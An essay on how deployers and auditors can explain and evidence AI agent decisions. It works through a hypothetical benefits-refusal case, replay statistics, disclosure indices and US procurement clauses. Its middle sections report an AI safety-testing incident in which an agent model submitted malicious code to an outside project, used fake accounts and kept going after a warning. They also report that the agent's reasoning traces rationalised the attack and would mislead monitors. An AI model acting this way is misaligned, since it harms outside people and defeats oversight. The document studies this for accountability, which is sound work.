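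In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill accepts that people are opaque but denies that machines are opaque in the same way. Human thinking evolved slowly and works in much the same way from person to person, so people know roughly how others go wrong, as when a caseworker dislikes a certain street. AI systems change fast, and developers train them on different data for different purposes, so their prejudices may take forms that nobody is looking for. If Hill is right, the stricter standard for machines is a response to greater risk and therefore not a double standard.

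Krishnan (2020) argues in *Against Interpretability* that "interpretability" has no precise meaning for algorithms, so nobody can check whether a technique achieves it. She adds that people usually want it as a means to other aims, such as justified decisions or an end to discrimination, and overlook other ways to achieve those aims. For example, a city worried about bias against certain streets could remove addresses from claims without understanding the model. Pedeferri (2021), summarizing the paper, notes that Krishnan doesn't claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concept.

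### What the city would have to do

| Requirement | For the benefit agent |
|---|---|
| Test the assembled system | Run the model, prompts, framework and income tool together on past claims whose right answers caseworkers have established |
| Retest after changes | Repeat the tests whenever anyone changes the model, a prompt, a tool or the framework |
| Limit its powers | Let it award claims, but send every refusal it proposes to a caseworker |
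| Allow reversal | Give the caseworker the time and authority to disagree |
| Assign liability | Make the city pay what a wrongly refused claimant lost, and settle by contract what it can recover from its suppliers |

Testing the model alone would not be enough. A model could answer every question about benefit law correctly and still refuse this claim, because the old income figure came from a tool and the instruction to "refuse when in doubt" came from the integrator.

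Singapore's official guidance, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), takes a similar approach. It comes from IMDA, the agency that regulates the country's media and promotes its technology industry. The framework recommends testing agents for accuracy, compliance with policy and correct use of tools, then introducing them gradually. It asks for human approval of high-stakes or irreversible actions. Because reviewers tend to defer to a capable machine, it also suggests monitoring how often they override the agent and how quickly they respond. For example, a caseworker who approves 200 refusals in an hour is going too fast to review them. The framework also treats logging as a core part of an agent, so it doesn't offer testing as a replacement for records.

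An agent that gets 1% of claims wrong has about a 5% chance of handling 300 test claims without a mistake (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). So if an agent handles all 300 correctly, the city can be reasonably confident that its error rate is below 1%, provided the test claims resemble the real ones. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the city would need about 3,000 test claims, all handled correctly. The answer key also has to be right. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in a well-known customer-service test because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

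The city might also have to retest even if it has changed nothing itself. This year, Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A city whose agent used the older model would have had test results for a model that no longer handled its claims.

Courts can hold a firm liable without examining how its model works. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot misinformed him about claiming a bereavement fare. The tribunal didn't need to know how the chatbot produced its answer. But that passenger found out the answer was wrong when the airline rejected his claim. The benefit claimant's letter doesn't mention the £2,050, so she may not realise she has a case.

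### One refusal

Suppose excellent tests show that 2% of the agent's refusals are wrong. About 20 of every 1,000 people it refuses should have received the money, and the claimant can't tell from that figure whether she is one of them.

Under the sixth view, she could ask for a review. A caseworker could then ask for a letter from her former employer and award the benefit without anyone explaining the model. That wouldn't help people who were refused for the same reason but didn't ask for a review.

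It is harder to say what she is owed if the higher figure is right and the caseworker upholds the refusal on that basis. The caseworker then has a good reason, but the agent may still have refused her because of her address.

Zerilli and colleagues think public decisions call for the kind of reasons a caseworker would give. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining behaviour by physics, by design, and by beliefs and desires. Saying that Mary is saving for a house answers the question of why she stays in on Saturday, while a description of her brain cells would not. Krishnan likewise argues that the path a signal takes through a neural network doesn't translate neatly into reasons that would justify the output.

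However, Mary's reason explains her evening only if it is why she stayed in. If she was avoiding somebody, saving for a house is a pretext, even if saving is sensible. Likewise, when a city gives reasons instead of computations, those reasons explain its decision only if they are why it made that decision.

Whether the caseworker's reasons are enough therefore depends on how the caseworker reviewed the claim. If the caseworker decided it again, with all the evidence and the power to award it, the new decision replaces the agent's, and the caseworker can give reasons for it as any official would. But a caseworker who starts from the refusal and looks for grounds to support it is only rationalising it. Even a thorough review doesn't explain why the agent refused the claim the first time, which some laws entitle the claimant to ask.

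### Agencies that must account for their reasoning

American administrative law may rule out relying on test results alone, at least when federal agencies make regulations. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) requires an agency to explain the deliberation behind its decision and forbids it to rely on factors that Congress didn't intend it to consider. *FAR from the APA*, by James Goodwin and Arvind Salem (Notice & Comment, 2026), argues that if an agency uses a model that relied on such a factor, the agency has in effect relied on it too, and has no way of knowing.

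The main example is SweetREX, a tool powered mainly by Google's Gemini that the government used to review more than 1,000 sections of the housing department's regulations. Staff who disagreed with a recommendation had to explain why in writing. This made it easiest to agree, so the staff review was a poor check on the model and would fail the sixth view's requirements.

The law may not require an agency to explain a model's computation. As Goodwin and Salem explain, courts are reluctant to probe the minds of officials, so they examine the agency's process instead. An agency could argue that it still owes a court only a record of the evidence it considered and the reasons its officials gave. But an accuracy score can't replace that record, because saying only that a rule came from a system that is right 97% of the time gives no reason for the rule.

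Goodwin and Salem want agencies to learn, at a minimum, how the developer trained the model. They think agencies should negotiate for this instead of buying AI through the fast procedure for commercial goods, which largely limits the government to the terms other customers get. This remedy seems too weak for the problem they describe. Knowing that a model learned from prejudiced internet posts would give an agency reason to worry, but it wouldn't show whether the posts affected a particular rule. Their argument also concerns rulemaking by federal agencies, so it doesn't settle what a city owes one benefit claimant.

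### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

If the city relies on tests, they have to predict how the agent will behave next time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 easy questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 groups of four. Those in each group required the same skill but differed in details such as names, order or layout. Each model answered every question six times, without tools.

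The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues used the repeated answers to estimate how often a model would get all four versions of a question right four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 86% by that standard.

If a model had an independent 3% chance of error on each attempt, it would get 16 in a row right only about 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The real figure is higher because errors cluster on particular questions. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time, and the rest from questions it got right only on some runs. A benefits agent whose answers vary between runs could give two people with identical claims different decisions. The city could reduce that by running each claim several times and taking the majority answer, but this wouldn't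 help with questions the agent always gets wrong.

Small differences between questions sometimes had a large effect on how often models failed. In one group, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version, which accounted for 78 of the group's 89 wrong answers. Someone who had tested only the other three versions would have seen few errors.

People didn't do better than the models on average. Working alone on one version of each question, they got 90.8% right. In a larger pool of questions, people were least accurate at logical deduction, which the models nearly always got right, and did well at counting objects and reading text in images, where the models were weak. That supports Hill, because a caseworker's sense of what is easy would be a poor guide to where the agent will fail. However, models from different companies often failed on the same version, so their errors may be less diverse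 than he suggests. Mistakes in reading images made up 73% of the wrong answers, and many wrong answers were off by one or had a single wrong element. An agent that reads scanned payslips could easily make such an error.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, and they tested single answers, not agents, so these percentages are not error rates for ordinary work.

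Defenders of the sixth view can reply that this is an argument for better tests. Kelly and colleagues found the inconsistency without opening any model, simply by asking more than once, and they call for similar tests of agents. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* already reports some. It ran 15 models as agents, five times on each task, and also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail on purpose. It measures consistency on a task as:

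consistency = (2 × success rate − 1)²

An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36. An agent that succeeds every time scores 1, but so does one that fails every time, so a buyer has to look at accuracy too. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose but overall reliability improved only slightly. The paper recommends that organisations set minimum scores for agents before they go live, and require more of agents that act without human approval.

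This reply is largely right about reliability. The city could even test for bias in advance by varying the addresses on its test claims, but someone would first have to think of addresses and everything else that might matter. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* itself warns against treating good scores as sufficient for deployment, and recommends continuing human oversight and monitoring alongside the tests. If none of the city's test claims came from someone who had recently left a job, 3,000 perfect results would be very weak evidence that the agent could handle this claim.

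## Which evidence can show what caused an action

The claimant's address, the £2,050 and the line "refuse when in doubt" were all in the model's input when the agent refused her claim. Any of them might have caused the refusal or made no difference to it. Calling one of them a cause means that changing only that factor would have made the agent act differently, or at least made the refusal less likely.

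A log records what the agent did, but not what it would have done if something had been different. Evidence of that usually comes from a replay, which means running the agent again from a recorded state with one thing changed. Researchers with access to the model's internals can instead change an activation, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they replaced a model's representation of Texas with its representation of California.

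Comparing past claims gives weaker evidence than a replay. The city might find that the agent more often refuses people whose income figures are old. But many of those people have just changed jobs, and their paperwork may be messier in other ways that could also explain the refusals. A replay avoids this problem by using the same claim on both sides of the comparison.

### A hundred replays of one refusal

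Suppose the city restores the claim to the moment after the income tool answered, with £2,050 in the model's input, and lets the agent continue from there 100 times. It refuses 62 times. The city then changes the £2,050 to £1,750, leaves everything else alone, and runs it another 100 times. Now it refuses 11 times. (These counts are invented.)

difference = 62% − 11% = 51 percentage points

A fresh set of 200 runs would give slightly different counts. The usual 95% interval allows for that:

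51 ± 1.96 × √(62 × 38 ÷ 100 + 11 × 89 ÷ 100) ≈ 51 ± 11

So the true difference is probably between about 40 and 62 points. This is strong evidence that the outdated figure made the agent much more likely to refuse this claim. It doesn't show how much an outdated figure matters in other people's claims.

Nor does it fully explain the refusal that happened. The agent refused 11 times in 100 even with the right figure, so it might have refused her anyway. At most 11 of the 62 refusals can be of that kind, which means that at least 51 of them, or 82%, depended on the old figure. Bürger and colleagues used the same formula in the thyroid experiment. (With only 100 runs on each side, sampling error could bring that minimum down to about 68%.)

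More replays would make the 82% more precise, but they wouldn't show which group her refusal belongs to. Reusing the same random draws wouldn't settle it either. Changing the income figure changes the odds of every later word, so the same draws may pick different text for reasons that have little to do with her income. A tribunal that asks what is more likely than not could reasonably decide in her favour on these numbers, though it would be relying on how the agent tends to behave.

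Weak effects are much harder to establish. If the agent refused 58 times with an address across town, the difference would be 4 points, with an interval from about −10 to 18. That result would be consistent with a large bias against her street or with no bias. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus 3 points would take about 2,000 replays of each version.

Replacing £2,050 with £1,750 brings the income under the £1,900 limit but also removes the conflict with the payslips, so those replays don't show the city which of the two led to the refusals. A third set of replays could use £1,850, which is under the limit but still conflicts with the payslips. If the agent still refused about 62 times, the conflict would be the cause. If refusals dropped to about 11, the agent was probably reacting to an income over the limit.

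### Causes that need each other

Now suppose the city also tests the line "refuse when in doubt", and gets these invented counts:

| Refusals in 100 replays | Line kept | Line deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated figure | 62 | 14 |
| Corrected figure | 11 | 8 |

Correcting the figure prevents 51 refusals, deleting the line prevents 48, and doing both prevents only 54. Most of the refusals needed both factors, because the figure creates the doubt and the line turns it into a refusal. By the formula above, at least 82% of the refusals depended on the figure and at least 77% on the line. These percentages add up to more than 100%, so they can't be shares of the blame. The tool vendor and the integrator could each truthfully say that the claimant would probably have got her money if the other had done its job.

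The opposite problem, overlooking a real cause, is easier to miss. Suppose the model would refuse anyone from her street and anyone whose recorded income was over the limit. It would still refuse her if only her income figure or only her address were changed, so a city that tested one factor at a time would conclude that neither mattered. To catch this, the city has to test combinations. Four factors with two settings each make 16 combinations, or 1,600 runs at 100 runs per combination, which is tedious but feasible for one disputed claim.

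### The July 2026 test

Investigators have applied this method to a real incident. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was measuring how well agents could retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work. On 28 July 2026, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual transfers of data out of its research systems.

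XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in 10 of 122 runs across seven models, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a software project whose maintainer was not involved in the test, and used fake accounts to press for approval. Nobody approved the code, and AISI found no real-world harm.

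On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations: *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) and *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's assessment reports unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. The two groups shared findings as they worked, so their investigations are not fully independent.

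The logs showed what the agent did and in what order. According to XenoSpectrum, Mythos 5 tried the permitted methods first and failed. It then settled on the project without properly checking that it was connected to the target. It continued after an outside developer warned that the code was malicious, and stopped only when it reached its token limit. None of this shows whether the model took the maintainer for a real person. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in early August AISI was still unsure "when the agent understood it was taking real world action".

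The reasoning trace seemed to show what caused the action. In it, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas" and wrote that they were simulated as part of the exercise. Taken at face value, this means the model acted on a factual mistake and would have stopped if it had known they were real.

### Replaying the incident with the facts corrected

Järviniemi and colleagues tested that explanation. On long runs, the framework periodically replaces the agent's history with a summary, much as Codex does. The researchers produced such a summary for the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted the code, then added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the internet was real. The agent resumed from the edited summary for up to 50 turns, with another model simulating its tools so that nothing reached the real internet. The researchers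 ran this 25 times at each of nine levels, from no added statements to all 16.

The statements made no visible difference. With all 16 included, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. A true rate of 90% would produce that result about 7% of the time, so the statements may still have had a small effect. The researchers also counted preparing an attack as continuing it. When they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model continued in only three of 25 runs.

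This counts heavily against the explanation in the trace. If the attack had depended on thinking the maintainer was simulated, strong evidence that the maintainer was real should have reduced it. An explicit prohibition did have a large effect, but the researchers added it to the 16 statements, so these runs can't show what effect it would have had alone.

The model's answers to direct questions make it less likely that it had failed to take in the added facts. The researchers gave it the same edited summaries and, instead of letting it resume, asked whether attacking would harm a real person and whether the attack was allowed. After about four added statements, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar gaps between answers and behaviour in five other models.

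A model's answer to a question is weak evidence of what it was computing while it worked, because the question changes the input and directs the model towards the maintainer. The results also depended on the question's wording. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap remained clear in three Anthropic models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but was slight or absent in the others. An auditor who relied only on questioning would have concluded that Mythos 5 recognized it should stop and would therefore do so.

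### Reasons that all pointed one way

When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often said no and gave poor reasons. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 kinds of invalid justification. In 90% of its answers, the model cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was part of the exercise, although human developers who use such assistants commonly keep one. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation, although Mythos 5 itself came out in June 2026.

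All 15 kinds of mistake supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which let the model carry on. Ordinary carelessness should produce mistakes on both sides. Mythos 5 also made these mistakes more often than less capable Anthropic models did. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suggest that training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion allows them to finish a task. That explanation fits the pattern well, but they had no details of how Anthropic trained the model and describe their evidence for the role of training as relatively indirect. A proper comparison would need a second model trained without the suspected pressure.

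The finding is a problem for auditing agents through their written reasoning. In the replays, between 11% and 57% of attacking runs, depending on the model, contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems, so a monitor looking for such reasoning would find none in the rest. A trace that justifies the action can also mislead the monitor. Järviniemi and colleagues relay Anthropic's conclusion that, in a different incident involving Mythos 5, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged the behaviour because the model's reasoning made it look acceptable.

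### Where the two investigations part

AISI also changed the model while keeping the situation the same. It ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios in which an agent had failed at a cyber task and could go on to attack someone outside that task.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
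| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

The model clearly matters a great deal. Opus 4.8's figure may be too low, because most of its runs hit a length limit before finishing. The table doesn't show why Anthropic's later models improved. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they suspected a test. Mythos 5's reasoning raised the possibility of an alignment test, meaning a test of whether it acts as its developers intend, in only 2% of runs, far less often than the newer Anthropic models' reasoning did.

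Both explanations could be partly right. AISI's caution seems justified, because the models that improved were also more likely to recognise the test. But test awareness can't fully explain the improvement, because GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated and still attempted the attack in nearly a third.

Internal analysis might separate the two. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) lists the AISI incident among the investigations Anthropic's interpretability team has invested in, and writes that such cases often depend on what a model was "thinking" or which contextual factors drove its decision. AISI's case relies heavily on text and behaviour. Lindsey also reports that a later model, Mythos 5.2, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so traces may contain less evidence for the next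 investigation.

Looking inside a model doesn't by itself establish what caused an action. Anthropic audited Mythos 5.2 with interpretability tools and, in 43% of transcripts, its automated judge linked signs of test awareness to a concrete choice by the model. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reasonably objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how that awareness changed the behaviour. To measure this, researchers would have to suppress the awareness inside the model, run the same situations again, and see whether the choices changed.

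### What stayed unexplained

The replays began when the attack was already under way, so they are much better evidence of why Mythos 5 continued than of why it started. This difference may be important because, according to XenoSpectrum's account of the two investigations, recognising harm early reduced attacks, but attacks almost never stopped once they had begun.

The experiments also didn't reproduce the incident exactly. The automatic summary had used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and real systems, and the researchers replaced these with neutral wording every time. Mythos 5 carried on anyway, so the original wording wasn't necessary by that stage. The experiments don't show whether similar wording earlier in the run helped set it on that course.

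The test itself may have been one of several causes that produced the action only in combination. Cyber Daily reports AISI's view that incorrectly configured tasks with no apparent solution had "pushed" the models towards more transgressive solutions. In some of these tasks, the instructions prohibited using the network that the intended solution required. Mythos 5 took the forbidden route in seven of the ten runs with that flaw. Those seven runs can't show how much the flaw contributed without the rate on correctly configured versions of the same tasks. The testers also had not told the models not to deceive people. AISI said that "it was not clear that such instructions were necessary" for models with alignment training.

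So open internet access, a task without a solution, a missing prohibition and the model's own tendencies may each have been necessary for the action. Järviniemi and colleagues report only on the model's tendencies. A fuller experiment would make the task solvable, restore the prohibition, or both, and start the replays from a point before the model chose its target. AISI is giving METR the transcripts for an independent review, which could include such an experiment.

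### What a replay needs

AISI was unusually well placed to find out what caused the action because it had the full transcript, the raw reasoning of closed models, and continued access to the model that had acted. An ordinary deployer would need at least these three things.

The first is the saved state, which is everything in the model's input at the chosen moment, including tool descriptions, memories and any summary of earlier steps. The choice of moment affects the answer. If the city restarts the benefit claim after the model has written "So refuse", it will get refusals whatever income figure it enters, because the model will mostly follow the conclusion it has already written.

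The method also needs the same model version, reasoning settings and hidden instructions from the provider. Exact repeatability matters less, because the method counts outcomes over many runs.

Finally, a replay needs simulated tools, because rerunning the benefit claim mustn't write 100 refusals to the case file. Recorded answers are enough while the agent makes the same calls as before, but if it asks for a letter from the former employer, the simulation has to generate one. AISI used a language model for this. A model under test may notice that the tools are simulated, which changes something the replay was supposed to hold fixed. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the incident because it was too often aware of the simulation.

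An outsider can't inspect a closed model to check that everything else stayed the same, but can compare the replays with real decisions. The city could take 1,000 claims the agent has already decided and replay each one 20 times with nothing changed. If the replays match live use, then among the claims the agent refuses in about 60% of replays, it should have refused about 60% in live use. If it refused only 30%, the version, the hidden instructions or the simulated tools must differ in some way that matters, and the city shouldn't trust the replays to explain a refusal.

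Passing that check would show that replays reproduce the agent's ordinary behaviour, but it wouldn't fully show that they identify causes correctly, since a model might handle an edited file differently if it detected signs of editing. Researchers could test this with an open-weight model trained to react to a known factor, such as certain streets. One team would have only the access that customers of a closed model get, and would use replays to try to identify the factor and measure its effect. Another team would have the weights and know the factor and the size of its effect. If the first team succeeded across many planted factors, including ones that worked only in combination, replays of closed models would deserve considerable trust.

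## Who in the supply chain can hand over the evidence

No single company holds everything needed to replay the benefit claim. The city owes the claimant an explanation, but it depends on an integrator, which depends on a model provider and a tool vendor.

| Layer | What it could hand over about the claim | What it tends to withhold, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Which version answered, the provider's hidden message, and any raw reasoning it kept | Raw reasoning and weights, which rivals could copy; safety rules that attackers could study; searches of its records, which cost staff time |
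| Framework maintainers | Nothing about the claim, only the code and its built-in prompts | Usually nothing |
| Tool vendor | Where the £2,050 came from, and its date | Its sources and full records, which are its product and contain other people's pay |
| Integrator | The system prompt, the settings and the action log | Prompts and workflows that it reuses for other customers |
| Deployer (the city) | The case file, caseworkers' notes and any logs it received | Fraud-check thresholds and other claimants' data |

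The maintainers' row covers integrators that run their own copy of the framework. Some businesses instead build agents on a hosted product such as Microsoft Copilot Studio, and the company running that product may then hold the logs.

The date of the income figure is probably the easiest evidence in the table to provide, and among the most useful to the claimant. If the tool had returned a date with every figure, the log would contain it and the model might have detected that the £2,050 was old. The vendor could supply these dates without giving anyone access to its database.

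### What companies publish

*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, records what the developers of 30 prominent agents disclose. The researchers started with 95 candidates and kept general-purpose products that the public could use without programming and that could make at least three tool calls unaided. Each product also had to meet a measure of importance, such as having a developer worth at least $1 billion. Seven researchers filled in 45 fields per agent from public documents, websites, demos and correspondence with developers, with a cut-off of 31 December 2025. At least one other researcher reviewed each entry. They didn't test the agents' behaviour.

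Of the 240 fields about safety, 135 had no public information. Twenty-five of the 30 agents came with no internal safety results, and only four had published safety evaluations of the agent itself. Nearly all the agents ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models.

The researchers recorded facts about the agent, not the model underneath, so a firm that only pointed to its provider's model card got no credit. That seems right, because a model card can't describe an integrator's prompt or tools. But a blank field shows only that the firm published nothing, and the firm might still give the information to a paying customer who signed a confidentiality agreement. The index also leaves out specialised products, so it wouldn't include a benefits agent.

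For model providers, the nearest equivalent is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scored 13 companies on 100 indicators covering areas such as training data, computing power, evaluations and the effects of models in use. Seven companies prepared their own reports, and the researchers gathered the information for the other six. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, close to the 2023 average of 37.

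The researchers rewrote many of the indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, which may explain part of that fall. Companies that had appeared before also lost points: Mistral 37, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2. They faced the new indicators too, so their drops don't purely reflect changes in behaviour. Some of the decline is certainly real. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

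IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. This gap weakens any provider's claim that it can't disclose more. The companies behind GPT, Claude and Gemini were in a middle group that averaged 36. Wan and colleagues suggest that big companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little incentive to be highly transparent.

A provider could score 100 on the index without being able to help the claimant with the refusal. The index measures what a company discloses about its models and practices in general, but the claimant needs to know which model answered a specific request that afternoon.

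### The contractors' objection

The duties in GSA's June draft covered the whole supply chain. Letson and colleagues note that this included companies that might have no direct contract with the government.

Firms that sell to the government objected that they couldn't enforce this. The most detailed objection is in the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), filed on 3 August. It argues that most contractors integrate or use a model that somebody else owns, so they can't "compel the level of intermediate-step disclosure the proposed clause requires".

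Under the draft, a contractor could show diligence either by writing the clause's requirements into its suppliers' contracts or by getting a signed statement from each supplier that it had met them. According to the Coalition, neither works with the major model providers, which sell on non-negotiable standard terms and don't sign statements for individual customers. The clause would still have overridden those terms as far as the government was concerned, so a contractor that couldn't get a provider to change them would have been in breach of its government contract.

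The Coalition raises the same problem about documents and updates. The draft let agencies request information on a model's decision-making logic, which only the developer has. It also required 30 days' notice of any planned change of model, but a contractor may not hear of a change until the provider publishes release notes, if it publishes any.

This objection is strong when the evidence is raw reasoning, training data or an unannounced update. It is much weaker for intermediate steps, which the integrator can log without anyone's permission. The Coalition accepts that contractors can document their own prompt configuration, retrieval checks and output sampling. Those records cover two of the four possible causes of the refusal reasonably well: the prompt line and the figure the tool returned.

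Contractors are also protecting evidence of their own. The Coalition asked GSA to exclude independently developed prompt libraries, "orchestration logic" and agent frameworks from government ownership, because its members reuse them for other customers. That is a fair reason for contractors to keep ownership, but it doesn't justify keeping a prompt from an inspector, since a city can read a prompt without owning it.

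Other industry groups disagreed about who should bear the duties. The Business Software Alliance argued that contractors can't "flow up" requirements to model developers, and wanted the clause to cover only those developers. Its members include OpenAI and Microsoft, so at least one member holds the evidence that it says contractors can't get. The Professional Services Council, another contractors' association, called the duties on developers of open-weight models unworkable in comments summarised in PSC (2026). Such a developer may never learn who has downloaded its model, let alone sign a contract with them. Will's *‘Hallelujah’* reports that Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule.

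### GSA's answer

Nvidia proposed a different principle, which Will quotes: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." GSA's final clause largely follows it. Contractors must now pass the requirements down only to subcontractors that handle government data, and must use "best efforts" to vet them. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* adds that GSA deleted its definitions of developers, operators, integrators and service providers. It also says that a contractor can show compliance through contract terms, suppliers' statements and records of its own checks.

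If a federal agency bought the benefit agent, a provider that ran the model on its own servers would receive the claim, so it could fall under the clause as a subcontractor. The framework's maintainers, or the developer of a model that the integrator had downloaded, would not receive the claim, so the clause would not cover them. This limit is sensible for evidence about one decision, because a company that never received the claim has no record of it. But it leaves out evidence about training. If an open-weight model had learned to score claims from the claimant's street as less credible, the clause would not require its developer, which might know why, to tell the agency.

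The final clause also kept the duty to report intermediate steps, which early summaries of the clause had left unclear. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) reports that contractors must provide a summary of recorded actions, routing between models, retrieval sources and access by human reviewers. They must provide it through a documented programming interface, with an audit trail for administrators. The clause describes this summary as "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning".

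That wording addresses most of the Coalition's complaint, since an integrator can compile such a summary from its own logs. It also keeps agencies from mistaking a list of steps for an account of causes. But the duty applies only to the extent that the system performs and records these functions, so a contractor may have little to disclose if its agent records little. An agency that wants the £2,050 in the summary should therefore specify before signing that the system must record tool results. If a required capability is missing when the agency awards the contract, the contractor can make its best efforts to build it and offer an interim substitute.

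### Can a large buyer change the terms?

Contractors describe providers' terms as fixed, but a customer as large as the government may be able to negotiate them. The Coalition itself suggests that GSA negotiate government terms directly with the leading model companies and publish a list of those it has accepted. That suggestion makes sense only if GSA can get terms that an integrator can't.

The transparency index offers some support. Its three top scorers all sell mainly to businesses, whose purchasing departments ask questions that the public doesn't. In 2024, companies also published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each after the researchers requested reports. Scores fell a year later, which suggests that gains from requests alone may not last.

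The US government's dispute with Anthropic early in 2026 is evidence on the other side, though only indirect, because it concerned permitted uses rather than disclosure. Burr's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* describes a reported ultimatum from the Defense Department that the company allow its model's use for "all lawful purposes". After the dispute, the government ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. One of the world's largest buyers had pressed a provider to change its terms and ended up, at least for a time, without that provider.

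A city has far less leverage than the Pentagon. Its best chance is probably to buy jointly with other cities, or to copy disclosure terms that a larger customer has already won. Either would be easier if large buyers published those terms.

### Retired models

Even a cooperative provider may be unable to let the city rerun an old claim, because models are retired. Zava reports that on 30 September 2026, Anthropic told developers that a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 would retire on 30 November, 61 days later. If the benefit agent had used that version and refused the claimant on 3 November, she would have had 27 days to ask for a replay. If the city kept her log for six months, it would have been unable to rerun her claim itself for most of that time. After the retirement date, only Anthropic could rerun it, and only if it had kept the weights and was willing.

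OpenAI scheduled its evaluation service to close on the same day. A customer using it to compare an old model with its replacement would have had to rebuild its tests while the old model was being retired.

GSA's final clause lets agencies run their own automated tests on the system as their staff use it. It also keeps the March draft's requirement that contractors make reasonable efforts to let an agency try a model's successor while the old model still runs. That duty is lighter when an outside provider retires the model. The contractor must then pass on the provider's notice within five business days and make its best efforts to supply the successor once it is available. Most integrators build on somebody else's model, so the lighter duty will probably apply in most cases.

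A deployer could use the notice period to preserve evidence as well as to test the new model. Suppose 1,000 refusals are still open to appeal. The city could run each claim 20 times unchanged, 20 times with the claimant's own income figure and 20 times with a different address. That is 60,000 runs, which is a lot for a small city, but the city can't gather this evidence after the notice period ends. It could reduce the number by testing only the claims in which the payslips and the tool disagreed.

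### Which model answered?

Providers announce when they retire a model, but they can change a model, its hidden instructions or its server settings under the same name without telling customers. They might also send some requests to a different model when their servers are busy. A customer whose unchanged prompts began to give different results would want to know whether the cause was chance or a new model.

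A customer can test for this from outside by asking the same questions at intervals. The best questions are ones on which the model's answer varies between runs, because a question that it always answers correctly would hide most changes. Suppose the city sends one borderline claim 200 times in March and gets 140 refusals, then repeats this in April and gets 112:

difference = 70% − 56% = 14 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about ±9

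Something has probably changed, but the test can't identify what, because new weights, a new hidden message or a different number format could each produce the same shift. Also, if the city tracks 20 such claims and nothing has changed, about one will still cross the usual 95% threshold by chance, so it should repeat the test before accusing anybody.

Partial substitution is harder to catch. If the provider sends a tenth of requests to a cheaper model that refuses this claim only 20% of the time, the overall rate falls from 70% to 65%. The city would need nearly 700 runs in each month to cut the margin of error to five points, and more to detect the change reliably.

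When a hosting company runs an open-weight model, the customer can run the published weights on a machine it controls and check whether the company's answers follow the same pattern. A customer of a closed model can only compare the service's answers with answers the same service gave earlier, which won't help if the provider swapped in a different model before the first test.

This kind of test measures the service on the day it is run, so it cannot show which model handled the claimant's request on 3 November. The city needs a record made at the time. A provider could attach a signed statement to each response, giving the exact version and a fingerprint of its hidden message. The fingerprint would keep the message secret, but an auditor who later saw the message could check that it was the one in use. The city would still have to trust that the provider signed truthfully, though a false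 statement would at least give a court something definite to examine, which a model name in a log seldom does.

### Passing duties down by contract

The most direct remedy is for each buyer to require evidence from its supplier, which then requires it from its own supplier. The city's contract could require the integrator to keep full inputs and outputs, and the integrator's contract could require the tool vendor to date every income figure. This works well between firms that negotiate their contracts, but not with a provider whose terms are fixed or with the developer of a free download.

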